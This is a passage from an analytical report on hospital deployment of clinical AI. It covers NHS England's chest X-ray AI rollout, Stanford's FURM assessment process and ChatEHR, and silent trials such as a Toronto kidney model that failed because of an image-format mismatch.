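Another network took the opportunity to move its trusts to a common PACS. This delayed the AI, because replacing an image system is a far larger job than adding a program to it. The delay may be worthwhile if the network later adds other AI tools, but a hospital judged only on its launch date would have good reason to choose the quicker, messier connection.

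Ramsay and colleagues don't give average launch times for networks with shared and mixed systems, so the size of the advantage is unknown. It is also hard to separate from other strengths, because several independent trusts that have already agreed to buy the same PACS probably work well together, which would help with contracts and training too.

Once the connection worked, staff still had to decide how to use the results. In one trust, reporting radiographers started using new codes, but radiologists told them to stop immediately because they disliked the wording. A radiographer said this led to repeated stopping and starting.

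### Trusts with and without a project manager

Interviewees consistently thought a dedicated project manager made a large difference. One network's manager said a trust with its own project manager was well ahead of the others, which had given the job to PACS administrators or a radiology manager. A reporting radiographer in a trust without a project manager said the team learned about tasks only when somebody asked why they hadn't done them.

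A radiographer has time to coordinate the departments only between patients, and may not know whom to ask. Network staff did some of this work, but they had several trusts to look after.

The evaluators' second-phase interviews support this account. Trusts often gave the role to IT specialists, data managers or clinicians, in addition to their normal work or instead of it, and in some places their inexperience delayed the launch. These comparisons come from interviews rather than a count of launch dates, and a trust that can spare a project manager may be better staffed in general. Still, the explanation is plausible enough that a hospital would be unwise to wait for stronger proof.

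The Fund did not solve this problem. Ramsay and colleagues found no money set aside for the extra work of installing the AI, so departments paid for staff from existing budgets. Taking clinicians away from patients to do this work could also lengthen the queues that the software was meant to shorten.

### Training, and deciding which X-rays are urgent

Eight networks planned to train a few "super users", who would then teach their colleagues. The training covered how results appear on screen and a rule that readers must finish their own assessment of an X-ray before looking at the AI's. Some staff wanted more practice on real cases, and some still lacked confidence afterwards. One radiographer was supposed to find an online course but had not had time to look. The super users had no protected time for teaching.

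Networks also had to decide how to use the software. Nine used it on X-rays and one on CT scans. Eight wanted it to sort cases by urgency, and five wanted it to spot misplaced feeding or breathing tubes, usually because their trusts had had safety incidents involving these tubes. Networks differed on which patients to include and whether to tell patients about the software. Four planned to use posters, leaflets or local media, and two had no plans to inform patients.

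Sorting by urgency requires a decision about which findings count as urgent, and this decision determines how much work the AI creates. *AI chest X-ray tool made available to radiologists* (Hughes, 2024) reported that Greater Manchester was one of the six networks that chose software from Annalise.ai. The program looks for 124 findings, such as a lung mass or fluid around the lung, but "cancer" is not one of them. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes how seven trusts in Greater Manchester chose the findings that would move an X-ray up the queue.

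The Manchester team first ran the program in shadow mode, hiding its results from clinicians, on 13,802 X-rays requested by family doctors in June and July 2024. The team also ran it on old X-rays from 1,282 people with lung cancer. Assuming that 1% of the new X-rays (138) showed a cancer, the team estimated the effects of three lists of findings.

| Findings treated as urgent | X-rays moved up the queue | Share of all X-rays | Estimated cancers among them |
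|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1,490 | 10.8% | 125 |
| 32 | 2,987 | 21.6% | 132 |
| 41 | 5,234 | 37.9% | 134 |

The team chose the list of 32. It moves about 1,500 more X-rays up the queue than the shortest list does, and reaches seven more cancers. The longest list would mark another 2,250 X-rays urgent but reach only two more cancers. More than a third of the queue would then be urgent, so patients with cancer would also gain less from the priority.

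The estimates are probably optimistic, because Bramley and colleagues left out cancers that the original reader had not reported as abnormalities and tested the chosen list on the same X-rays they had used to choose it. Annalise.ai and Sectra, which supplied the platform the software ran on, each employed one of the paper's authors. The exercise still gave the trusts a way to match the software to the number of urgent X-rays their staff could read, and the team has made its spreadsheet available to other NHS sites.

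### Measuring the starting point

NHS England released the money on condition that trusts first supplied figures on how their service worked without AI, which it planned to compare with later figures. Seven of the ten networks had trouble producing the data quickly, and at the time of the evaluation only 8 of 11 had submitted any.

Many of the figures did not exist in a usable form. Imaging systems did not record when a radiologist started reading an X-ray, so trusts estimated reading times by asking staff. Cancer diagnoses were in a different database. Records did not link a chest X-ray to the CT scan it led to, so an analyst could not tell whether a patient's X-ray on Monday had led to their CT on Thursday. One network collected the data centrally, which spared its trusts the work and gave the network practice in handling such data.

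The LungIMPACT trial had the same difficulty. Its median wait for a CT was longer than its median wait for a cancer diagnosis, because the CT figure includes many scans that were unrelated to the X-ray. Among patients whose X-ray report included a CT request code, the median wait for a CT was six days with AI prioritisation and seven without.

Poor data remained a problem after the launches. Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, one of the evaluators, told the Nuffield Trust that the most surprising finding was how badly equipped many trusts were to monitor the AI's effects. The trusts' ability to do this had apparently played no part in deciding which sites received funding.

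### The programme in 2026

In June 2026 the government announced another £20 million to bring the X-ray software to every NHS trust in England by 2029. According to its press release, *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, the technology is available in half of England's trusts. If this means acute trusts, it is about 62 of 124, which would fit with nearly all of the original 66 having gone live. The new deadline allows about three years, compared with six months in 2023.

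The government also said that AI had given more than 4 million patients a faster diagnosis or all-clear. Nobody can know how long each patient would have waited without it, so the figure probably includes everyone whose X-ray the software processed. The KPMG article, published a month later, gives 3.2 million X-rays. There can't be more patients than X-rays, so one of the figures must be out of date or count something else.

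The steady rise from 24 trusts to 43 and then to roughly half the country is good evidence that hospitals can overcome the barriers to installing this kind of AI. Disputes with suppliers, slow committees and incompatible image systems delayed installation by months or, in some trusts, by more than a year, but few seem to have stopped a trust permanently. Staff in the second phase of the evaluation were generally positive about the software and valued it as a second pair of eyes.

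However, the trusts had unusual help, including national money, weekly meetings between the networks and NHS England, and products already approved as medical devices. They could copy each other's documents, and experienced networks advised new ones. A single hospital trying to install a model from its own university would have few of these advantages. The Fund's record is therefore stronger evidence for national programmes than for hospitals managing on their own.

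### Whether patients have benefited

The number of trusts using the software does not show whether it helps patients. NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and devices, reviewed AI for chest X-rays in 2023 and found too little evidence to recommend any product for routine use. NHS England bought the software anyway. One defence of that decision is that only real use could supply the missing evidence, but collecting that evidence required better data than most trusts had.

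The main official claim is that the time to report the relevant X-rays fell from about eight days to four. The press release compares a current average with earlier times for "the most complex cases", while the KPMG article applies both figures to abnormal cases. Both compare periods before and after the AI arrived. Ramsay and colleagues had warned against reading too much into such comparisons, because some networks were reorganising their reporting and introducing new software at the same time. In some places, backlogs and reporting times were improving before the AI was in use.

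The second phase, which looked at actual use, had mixed results. Where the evaluators could measure it, the AI prioritised about 90% of the images with a high suspicion of cancer, and these were more likely than less urgent images to be reported within 24 hours. But the number of people sent for follow-up rose in some trusts and fell in others, and the evaluators couldn't establish why. Trusts without serious shortages of CT capacity had better outcomes.

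The evaluators also compared costs and health with the period just before the launch. Costs were lower with AI, and there was a negligible gain in quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length and quality of life. Lower costs and better health would normally make a strong case for buying AI, but the tiny health gain weakens it. The saving may also be smaller than it appears, because trusts recorded their installation costs incompletely.

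Woznitza and colleagues provide the only randomised evidence. In the LungIMPACT trial, faster reporting did not lead to earlier CT scans or diagnoses, and they recommend against using AI to prioritise X-rays requested by family doctors. Eight of the ten networks in the Fund's evaluation had planned to use AI to prioritise patients, though not all of them limited this to X-rays requested by family doctors.

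National guidance says patients should have a CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, and preferably on the same day. Of the more than 93,000 X-rays in the trial, 477 led to a CT within 72 hours and 172 to one on the same day. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, quotes Woznitza as saying, "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next". After the X-ray is reported, the patient has to be told the result, get a scan and a clinic appointment, and have their case discussed at a specialist meeting.

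The trial doesn't rule out a benefit elsewhere. The trusts in the trial typically reported an X-ray within two days even without prioritisation, so there was little time to save. If abnormal X-rays waited eight days in some of the Fund's trusts, halving the wait could matter there, provided the hospital has CT appointments available. This comparison is only rough because the two sets of figures cover different mixtures of patients.

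AI might also help by finding cancers that people miss. In 53 of the 558 cancers in LungIMPACT, the software marked something abnormal on an X-ray that the radiologist or radiographer reported as normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when the software and the reader both marked the X-ray as abnormal. The readers could see the software's marks and had set them aside, perhaps because most of its disagreements with them needed no action. Experts reviewed 26,505 such disagreements and found nothing to act on in 81% of them. The paper's abstract gives 6,750 cases needing action, but the detailed table adds up to 4,994. The difference is the 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed.

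NHS England could get much better evidence from the remaining trusts by choosing at random which of them start first. It could then compare the early trusts with those still waiting, and other changes in the health service would affect both groups alike. It would need to collect times to CT and diagnosis from every trust before the first one goes live, and to fund the analysts that many trusts lacked in 2024.

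## Assessing whether a model can be deployed: the Stanford process

Many English trusts took on chest-scan software before they knew who would run the project, how the software would connect to their image systems, or which data they would use to judge whether it worked. In an implementation assessment, staff look for such problems before the hospital uses a model, and work out whether the hospital can deploy it and whether doing so would be worthwhile.

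Stanford Health Care in California calls its process a FURM assessment, after "fair, useful and reliable AI models". Callahan and colleagues, most of whom work at Stanford Health Care or the university's medical school, described the method and its first six uses in 2024. The assessment covers a model and its workflow together, not only the model's accuracy.

| Stage | Question | What the team works on |
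|---|---|---|
| 1. What and why | Is the tool worth having? | The problem, simulated usefulness, finances, ethics |
| 2. How | Can this hospital run it? | Model design, training and testing, computing, owners and rollout |
| 3. Impact | How will the hospital know whether it works? | A plan for a trial and a plan for monitoring |

Tools already in use when the data science team formed can go straight to the later stages. Every new proposal starts at Stage 1.

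### Who takes part and who decides

A proposal may come from a clinician who has noticed a problem, a researcher with a finished model or a company selling a product. The data science team also interviews managers and shadows staff to find problems that nobody has reported. One team member coordinates each assessment, and specialists lead its parts. For example, financial analysts make the projections and ethicists conduct the ethics interviews.

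The proposers first attend a session on what to expect, then an intake interview that supplies most of the facts for Stage 1. At the end of each stage, the team goes through its written report with them. The report contains a summary, the findings on each component, a recommendation and the next steps. If the team advises against going further, it tells the proposers which changes might alter its view.

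Stage 1 reports contain a recommendation, but the Data Science Executive Committee decides which tools move to Stage 2 and which get computing, technical staff and money. The committee is made up of leaders from the hospital and the medical school, and it discusses the reports at a monthly meeting. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026), Stanford's top executives attend such committees themselves instead of sending deputies. This probably saves time, because the people who control the budgets hear the case directly.

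The assessors are not fully independent, because in the paper's worked example the data science team helped to assess a model it had built. Finance staff, ethicists and the executive committee provide some check, but a hospital that copies the method would do well to have somebody other than the developers judge the model's accuracy.

### Stage 1: is the tool worth having?

The paper's appendix contains all three reports for one tool, Stanford's screening for peripheral artery disease. The team removed most patient numbers and all dollar amounts but kept the reasoning.

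The report begins with the problem, which is that doctors often find the disease late, sometimes when the patient already needs an amputation. The model would score patients aged 50 or over who have a Stanford primary care doctor, no cancer and no earlier diagnosis of the disease. Patients who score above a threshold would have the ankle test, and those with an abnormal result would see a specialist. A diagram shows each step and who carries it out. The team can assess a task before anyone has trained a model for it.

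The team then simulates the workflow in APLUS to see how far staffing limits the benefit. If the specialist could see two patients a day, the hospital gained almost nothing from having nurses follow up more than three.

The team then projects the finances for the launch year and the five years after it, and compares them with carrying on as before. The costs include building or buying the model, maintaining it, paying the staff who act on its output, and providing the care that follows. The artery tool looked profitable, with a large part of the revenue coming from heart and blood vessel procedures on newly diagnosed patients. But a significant part of the margin came from testing people who turned out not to have the disease. If the model flags 100 patients and 70 don't have the disease, the hospital still bills for those 70 tests. The report warns that insurers may object.

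A 10% rise in the share of patients flagged would increase the projected profit, so a finance department looking only at its own figures would favour a low threshold. A higher threshold would be better for patients who would otherwise have needless tests, and for the specialist whose appointments would fill up. This is a reason to keep the financial projection separate from the estimate of usefulness.

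The ethics part covers seven principles: responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability, governance, avoiding harm, and patients' autonomy. Interviewers ask who is responsible if the model fails, whether staff could switch it off, and what patients should be told about it. One aim of the artery tool was to find more cases among women and people who aren't white, but most of the patients it would cover were white. The hospital might therefore never have enough data to tell whether the tool helped these groups. The ethicists also expected other staff to start using a score in the chart for unplanned purposes.

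For this first report, the ethicists spoke only to the people leading the tool's design. The Stanford lab that does this work, HEAL-AI, now interviews eight to ten people for each tool, including developers, clinicians and patients, according to *Our Process*. A standing panel of patients, whom the lab trains in the basics of AI, discusses issues such as consent and how to balance false alarms against missed cases. Outside experts in AI ethics check the draft, and the lab aims to finish within 30 days.

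Michelle Mello, who co-directs the HEAL-AI lab, told a US House subcommittee that in most cases the lab's recommendations improve the plans for monitoring and training rather than halt deployment (Mello, 2025, *Supportive Structures for Healthcare AI Innovation and Adoption*). The lab says it also sometimes helps the hospital refuse a tool, but doesn't say how often.

### Stage 2: can this hospital run it?

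Stage 2 deals with most of the barriers in the earlier sections. The team works out whether, and how, the hospital can deploy the tool with its existing infrastructure and personnel. Callahan and colleagues say that in some cases it won't be able to, for example if the required technical infrastructure doesn't exist. A model can therefore fail at this stage even if it is accurate, useful and affordable.

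**Model formulation.** The team specifies what the model predicts, for whom and over what period. This takes little work if a researcher or vendor already has a model. The artery model gives the probability that a patient will develop the disease within a year.

**Training and testing.** The team chooses a type of model, the data and the measure of success. For the artery tool, it specified a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The model would learn from patients with at least two separate codes for the disease and from nine times as many patients with none, to match how common the disease is. The developers would use only records from at least 60 days before the diagnosis, to avoid codes that give away the diagnosis, a problem Ramadan and colleagues found in many published models. The team would train the model on 80% of the patients and measure its AUROC on the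 rest.

The tool is meant to find people whose disease doctors have missed, but the training data counts those people as healthy because they have no code. The model therefore learns partly who gets diagnosed, and the test on the remaining 20% has the same flaw. The Stage 2 report doesn't discuss this problem, but the Stage 3 report suggests that later versions could learn from ankle test results instead.

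A deep learning model performed best in the Stage 1 simulation, and the Stage 2 report does not explain why a random forest was chosen instead. The choice may make little difference. When nurses followed up the highest scores first, the simulated benefit hardly differed between the models, because the specialist had only two appointments a day.

**Local infrastructure.** The team records each input's source, how often it is updated, how a program must convert it, and whether the model will run on site, in the cloud or on a vendor's computers. It also checks whether an existing model can run on live data or needs rewriting, which takes time and may cost money. To speed this up, the team has designed several standard set-ups and recommends the most suitable one.

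The artery model runs in batches, which is good enough because a patient's risk over the next year changes little from day to day. A cloud program logs in to the EHR, which is on the hospital's own computers, and retrieves the patients' data. It loads the approved version of the model, computes the scores, saves the data and scores for monitoring, and sends the scores back to the EHR through a controlled gateway.

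**Organisational integration.** The team names the people who will own the tool.

| Role | Responsibility | Who held it for the artery tool |
|---|---|---|
| Service line owner | The budget | A leader in cardiovascular health |
| Physician champion | Leading the workflow and answering questions about it | A vascular medicine specialist |
| IT champion | The software and its connections | A director of digital health technology |

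The team also plans training, the rollout, and incentives for staff to use the tool. Ideally, the team has already identified the service line's representative and the budget owner during Stage 1. In Becker's *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI*, chief data scientist Nigam Shah says the questions include whose budget will pay to renew the licence.

The sample report ends by recommending that the team "proceed to silent deployment", meaning a silent trial, because the data science team's head of engineering had approved the deployment plan and the service line owner had approved the workflow and the resources it needed. The team had also compared the expected number of patients at each step with the available capacity, but the published version leaves out the figures.

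Stage 2 could end in a refusal for the hypothetical 60-bed hospital that wants a sepsis alert. The project would fail on local infrastructure, because the hospital's EHR can't send hourly vital signs, and on organisational integration, because the hospital has no data scientist and no doctor free at night. Either failure would be enough to stop the project. But the team would also say what could change the answer, such as a better data feed, a shared analyst from a larger hospital, or a model that needs data only once a day.

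### Missing pass marks

Stage 2 has no fixed standard of accuracy. *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit*, a paper on language models in public health, criticises FURM for this and proposes adding a measurable test to its otherwise well-informed decision. The sample report supports this criticism, since it names AUROC as the measure but gives neither a score nor a required minimum.

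The team could set a minimum precision for each tool before testing it, which would make it harder to justify accepting a disappointing result. The minimum would need to differ between tools, because a screening tool whose false alarms end with a painless test can be much less precise than one that sends patients for surgery.

Duke University's health system has a similar process for reusable instructions to a language model that searches patients' records. According to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), an instruction used by about one to five people must score above 85% on accuracy, completeness and relevance across at least five patient cases. Releasing it to 6–20 users requires at least 30 evaluated runs, and system-wide use requires approval and continuing automated checks. Two instructions had met the requirements for system-wide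 use.

Five cases are very few. If each case simply passes or fails, an instruction has to get all five right, because four out of five is only 80%. An instruction that is right 70% of the time would still get all five right about one time in six. The 30 runs at the next step are a much better test, and they happen before more than a handful of people rely on the result.

### Stage 3: how will the hospital know whether it works?

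Stage 3 produces a plan for evaluating the tool, first silently and then in what Callahan and colleagues call a "loud" deployment, in which staff see the output and act on it. It also produces a plan for monitoring, updating and eventually retiring the tool.

The team planned a randomised trial of the artery tool. They would rank eligible patients by risk and divide them between a group that staff would contact about testing and a group that would receive ordinary care. If the results after three months looked good, the hospital could switch to a staggered rollout that would eventually include everyone.

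The main measure of success was the number of patients diagnosed. This almost guarantees a favourable result, because people who have more tests receive more diagnoses. Amputations, heart attacks and deaths would show whether the diagnoses helped patients, but the plan was to measure most of these only after the 12-month trial. The number of patients in the trial, the power calculation (which shows whether a trial is large enough to detect an effect) and the assessment schedule were all "TBD". The report nevertheless described the plans as detailed and feasible and recommended going ahead.

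Monitoring a one-year prediction is also slow, since nobody can confirm that a patient has stayed free of a diagnosis until the year is over. The team therefore planned to take the patients diagnosed within three months and check how many the model had flagged. It would review the model quarterly in the first year, and the data scientists, physician champion and service line owner would decide together whether to retire it.

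The triggers for a review need more work. One is a change of more than one standard deviation, a measure of spread, in the average score. If this means the spread between patients, the trigger is far too lax. For example, if patients' ages averaged 65 years with a standard deviation of 10, the average would have to rise above 75 or fall below 55 to trigger a review. If it means the usual variation from month to month, chance alone would trigger a review in about one month in three.

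Stanford has since developed this stage further. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that the hospital now uses for both predictive and generative AI. It separates system integrity (whether the software runs without errors), performance (whether the output is still accurate) and impact (whether patients and clinicians still benefit). Each monitoring plan states who has to act when a measure changes and what they should do.

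### The first six tools

By the time of the 2024 paper, the team had completed Stage 1 for six tools.

| Tool | Patients affected a year | Financial projection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for peripheral artery disease | About 1,400 | Sustains itself | Advanced |
| Improving inpatient documentation and billing codes | About 35,000 | Sustains itself | Advanced |
| Estimating calcium in the heart's arteries from CT scans | About 5,800 | Sustains itself | Had not advanced, no reason given |
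| Avoiding emergency visits by cancer patients | About 700 | Needs outside support | Stopped, cost of nurses |
| Finding heart attacks in the emergency department | About 150 | Needs outside support | Stopped, too few patients |
| Identifying sepsis acquired in hospital | About 2,700 | Needs outside support | Stopped, cost of missed cases |

Callahan and colleagues say that a worthy project tends to help many patients, to be financially sustainable, and to raise only ethical concerns that the hospital can monitor or fix. They also say that a tool needn't pay for itself, as long as somebody acknowledges the extra cost and budgets for it. Among the six tools in this group, though, all three that needed outside support stopped. Six cases are too few to tell whether money decided the outcome, but anyone proposing a tool at Stanford would be wise to find a sponsor early.

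The heart attack tool would have reached only about 150 patients a year, so its cost per patient was high. Counting patients can be misleading because it ignores how much each one gains. Giving 150 patients an extra six months of healthy life each would add 75 years in total. A tool for 35,000 patients would need to give each of them about 19 hours to match that. The documentation tool advanced, although its main effect may be on billing and the ethics review warned that patients could pay more. The simulation estimates benefit per patient, but the paper doesn't report the results for these two tools.

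For the cancer tool, the proposers wanted to hire full-time nurses to contact patients at risk of an emergency visit. They had limited the tool to breast cancer, lung cancer and lymphoma, a small proportion of Stanford's cancer patients. Callahan and colleagues say that including other cancers could change the result. If two nurses cost $300,000 a year, for example, the cost is about $430 a patient for 700 patients and $150 for 2,000, provided the same two nurses have time for the extra calls. The ethicists worried that the model might direct help to people who already seek care readily, because it was trained on data from patients who came to the emergency department.

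The reason for stopping the sepsis tool is harder to follow. The team projected that the costs of the cases the model missed, such as longer stays, would be extreme compared with the gains from those it caught. But a hospital without the model also pays for sepsis that staff find late, so missed cases should count against the model only if staff become less watchful when no alert appears. Callahan and colleagues say their projections compare each tool with existing care, but they don't explain how they accounted for missed cases here.

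The calcium tool would have reached 5,800 patients and been self-sustaining, so it is surprising that it is not listed among the tools that advanced. The ethics reviewers had asked who would be responsible for following up the results, and this may have been the obstacle.

### No published refusal at Stage 2

All the stops for which reasons were given came at Stage 1. Only the artery tool had gone through Stages 2 and 3, and it passed both. Stanford doesn't appear to have published any case of refusing a tool at Stage 2, so there is no direct evidence of how strictly it applies that stage.

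One explanation is that Stage 1 removes some infeasible tools. The sample Stage 1 report already names the database that will feed the live model, and proposers who know the hospital can't supply their data may never apply. Stanford also has far better infrastructure than most hospitals. Its data scientists work in the IT department, alongside the staff who connect systems to the EHR. Refusals for lack of infrastructure are probably rare there, and would be much more common in a small hospital using the same checklist.

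The order of the stages suits Stanford for the same reason. Assessing a tool's value first avoids designing a data connection for one that isn't worth having. But a hospital with weak systems could spend two months on simulations and interviews before learning that its EHR can't provide the inputs, so it should ask its IT department about data feeds at the intake meeting. Callahan and colleagues partly allow for this, since they say their teams often work on several components at once.

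### How many assessments a year

In 2024 the team had enough staff to finish about one assessment a month, counting each stage as a separate assessment. It used Little's law, a theorem about queues, to work out how many it had to keep going at once:

assessments under way = assessments finished per month × months each one takes

With two assessments under way at a time and one finished each month, each takes about two months. If delays in ethics interviews or financial analyses raised the average to three months, the team would have to keep three under way to finish one a month. Little's law, which relates these figures, holds only for averages and when the backlog is steady, so it can't be used to predict how long any single assessment will take.

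The two-month figure comes from the estimated time for the parts of Stage 1. If Stages 2 and 3 each take as long, a tool that goes through all three in sequence needs about six months, before any silent trial or staff training.

The team aimed to deploy three to five tools a year, which is difficult at one assessment a month. Twelve assessments a year are enough to take four tools through all three stages if none fails. If one tool in three advances, as in the first six, the team could start about seven a year and deploy two or three. Deploying five would be possible only if some tools skipped a stage or later stages were much shorter.

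Hospitals also want far more tools than they could assess at this pace. The Mayo Clinic has more than 500 AI models. At one a month, Stage 1 assessments of all of them would take more than 40 years.

Stanford has therefore had to choose which tools to assess, though its public statements differ on this. Stanford Health Care's *Our Commitment to Using AI Safely, Responsibly, and Equitably* tells patients that the governance group assesses every new AI tool with FURM. Shah told Becker's that some uses, such as transcribing a Zoom meeting, wouldn't need an assessment, and that a wider process, the Responsible AI Lifecycle, determines which tools do. Shah's account is more believable, given the team's capacity. Sorting tools by risk is sensible, but a tool that staff wrongly classify as harmless at the start gets no full review.

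### Generative AI at Stanford

FURM suits a model with a fixed task, such as predicting one disease. It has been harder to apply to generative AI. When Stanford considered using GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages, the team did only the ethics part because it thought simulations and financial projections weren't needed before a pilot. Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care* (2024) reported plans to adapt the method to generative AI.

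The largest test so far is ChatEHR, which lets staff ask a language model questions about a patient's record from inside the EHR. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how it went through the Responsible AI Lifecycle, which requires FURM assessments depending on risk. Stanford had first offered a secure website, SecureGPT, but its use was limited because staff had to copy and paste records into it.

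A pilot of ChatEHR started with 15 users in January 2025 and grew to about 150. The team split 447 summaries that the system wrote in July into single facts and checked each fact against the patient's record. The average summary contained 2.5 unsupported statements, of which 0.74 had no basis in the record and 1.75 contradicted it, often by getting the order of events or a number wrong. The team presented the pilot's findings in August to the executives, who allowed a rollout to about 7,000 doctors and other senior clinicians in September. Users had to watch a training video that told them to verify the output before relying on it.

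The error rate was much the same after the launch, at 2.33 errors per summary, and half of the summaries had one error or none. Shah and colleagues don't say what rate would have stopped the rollout. Asking clinicians to check for errors is a weak safeguard when the purpose is to save them from reading the record, though a doctor who searches a long record by hand will miss things too. One pilot user said ChatEHR found a diagnosis from another hospital that helped specialists identify a cancer after almost 70 laboratory stains had failed to do so.

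Because the team can't test an open-ended chat tool in advance on everything users will ask, it sorts the logged questions into types and checks the most common types more closely. Requests for summaries made up about 30% of questions. For fixed tasks that the system repeats automatically, such as finding patients who may be suitable for hospice care, the team builds a set of cases with answers from clinicians. It retests the system on these cases whenever a vendor updates or withdraws the language model. This is close to Stage 2 testing, but it continues for as long as the tool is in use.

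Stanford uses seven of these automated tasks. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice suggestions on which they gave feedback. One task, which finds patients who could move to a less intensive unit, has no agreement rate because it began before the team consistently collected feedback. It is expected to bring in more than $2 million a year by freeing beds, so the hospital has a strong financial reason to keep it despite having less evidence than usual about its accuracy.

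The finance team now has its own tool for estimating value, which it uses when someone proposes a task, during implementation and after the task is in use. The tool estimates cost savings, time savings and extra revenue separately. The hospice task saves about 6,570 hours a year, equal to three full-time posts, but produces little measurable income because Stanford has no dedicated hospice unit. The hospital uses it anyway, which suggests that a weak financial case is not enough to stop an AI tool. Stanford's chief medical information officer, Christopher Sharp, told Healthcare Innovation that the hospital also counts "soft" value, such as the better experience that note-drafting software gives doctors.

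The estimates for the chat tool are much less reliable. Shah and colleagues assume that each question saves 10 minutes. With 100 daily users asking three questions each, that makes 50 hours a day, or about $2.2 million a year at $120 an hour. They count all 365 days and do not subtract the time spent checking answers. If each question saved four minutes, the value would fall below $900,000 a year. That is still far more than the roughly $20,000 a year it costs to run the language models, but not necessarily more than the cost of the staff who built the system.

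### Use outside Stanford

Callahan and colleagues acknowledge that they tried the method on only a few kinds of tool, and that it depends on financial data and cooperation between departments, which other institutions may find harder to obtain. Only the simulation comes as software. The other parts come as templates, interview guides and playbooks, and a hospital has to supply its own ethicists and financial analysts.

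Stanford offers the method to other health systems, but no other hospital appears to have published a FURM assessment. Some may use the method privately. The randomised trial of artery screening in San Diego extends one tool that Stanford assessed, not the assessment itself.

Large health systems have tended to write their own procedures. Wells, Nguyen and colleagues, most of whom work for a health system based in Charlotte, North Carolina, published one in *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* (2025). *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) cites a review of 35 frameworks for governing clinical AI and notes that accounts of putting one into practice remain rare. Stanford's six cases are therefore unusually informative, even though the hospital chose and described them itself.

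Nobody has shown that FURM assessments lead to better decisions. Stanford could test this by comparing its projections with the results, for example by checking whether the artery tool reached the 1,400 patients expected. It would also have to follow up on the tools it turned down, perhaps by looking at how similar ones performed at other hospitals. Otherwise, a hospital can't know whether the process stops good tools as well as bad ones.

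The sample reports contain at least one error that a reader should have caught. According to the Stage 1 summary, the eligible population for the artery tool will probably decline and reduce profits, but the detailed financial projections are based on it growing every year. Either an executive who read only the summary would have misunderstood the main assumption, or the analysts used the wrong one.

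Mello says most American healthcare organisations do little vetting of AI tools before using them, because the work takes resources and the law doesn't require it. Mello wants Congress to require hospitals to show that they have a process for vetting and monitoring AI, and wants public insurance payments to help cover the cost. Small hospitals would need that help. Stanford HAI reports that Stanford researchers are adapting the method for hospitals with smaller technology budgets, but a cheaper version would probably have to drop the simulations and most of the interviews.

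The Stage 2 questions would be the easiest to keep. A 60-bed hospital could go through them in one meeting with its IT manager, the head of the department that wants the tool and the vendor. They would need to establish where each input comes from, how up to date it is, how the output gets back into the EHR, and who will pay for the tool and act on its results. If they can't answer these questions, the hospital has good reason to delay signing the contract.

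## Silent trials and other checks before clinical use

In a silent trial, a hospital runs a finished model on current patients, hides the output from the people treating them, and compares the predictions with what later happens. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, also call this a shadow trial or silent evaluation, and argue that the lack of evidence on how AI products perform locally is a major gap. Stanford's data science team recommended a silent trial of its artery disease model before showing doctors any scores.

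### How a silent trial works

The team first freezes the model so that the results apply to one version. A program then finds eligible patients as they arrive, collects their data, runs the model and stores each score with the time it was produced. The team compares the inputs (how many values are missing, how old the patients are), the outputs (the average score, the share above the alert threshold) and the accuracy with those from earlier tests. Comparing inputs and outputs can reveal a fault within days. Checking accuracy takes longer because the team has to wait for the patients' outcomes.

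Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe software that runs silent trials in pathology. Mount Sinai and Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Technical University of Munich used it to test EAGLE, a model that uses an ordinary stained slide to predict whether a lung tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene. The software searches for new slides on a schedule and looks back over a set period each time, so it doesn't miss slides that arrive late. Because the searches overlap, it gives each combination of slide and model version a unique key and skips any it has already processed.

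The software also logs every run, including failures, so the team can see how many eligible cases it caught, how many runs failed and how long the results took. Each hospital still had to build and test its own connection to its laboratory system, and Campanella and colleagues don't yet know how much work the shared software saves.

### A kidney model that failed its silent trial

The clearest published case of a silent trial changing a model comes from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. The condition often goes away by itself, but some infants need an operation, and the model uses ultrasound images to predict which ones.

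On stored images, the model had an AUROC of 0.90. In a silent trial of 523 kidneys between August and December 2020, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. At the threshold the team had chosen, the model flagged every kidney.

The main cause of the poor performance was the format of the image files. The team had trained the model on compressed JPEG files, but the new images were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before the model read them, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. The team had first suspected differences between the patients, because the new infants were younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61) and more of the kidneys that needed surgery were on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

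The team had used the first trial's data to search for the solution, so it needed new patients to confirm that the solution worked. It retrained the model on the old and new images and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where the AUROC was 0.91. The model caught 97% of the kidneys that needed surgery but flagged 46% of those that didn't, so only about one flag in five was correct. The second trial included just 28 children who needed surgery.

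Clinic staff would soon have noticed a tool that flagged every child, but a partial fault would have been much harder to spot, for example if only one of the clinic's ultrasound machines saved its images in the new format.

More recent silent trials have also found models doing worse than on stored data, though by less. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (2026) describes a system that searches clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. It processed 884 notes over three months in 2025, and its severity ratings matched human review in 62% of them. The researchers attribute the overall decline in performance to changes in how clinicians wrote notes and in the mix of patients. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) reports a silent trial at Great Ormond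 Street Hospital in London of a model that predicts children's length of stay. The team ran the model on 1,052 admissions and calculated its results month by month, which can reveal a gradual decline that a single six-month figure would hide.

### Epic's sepsis model in Boston

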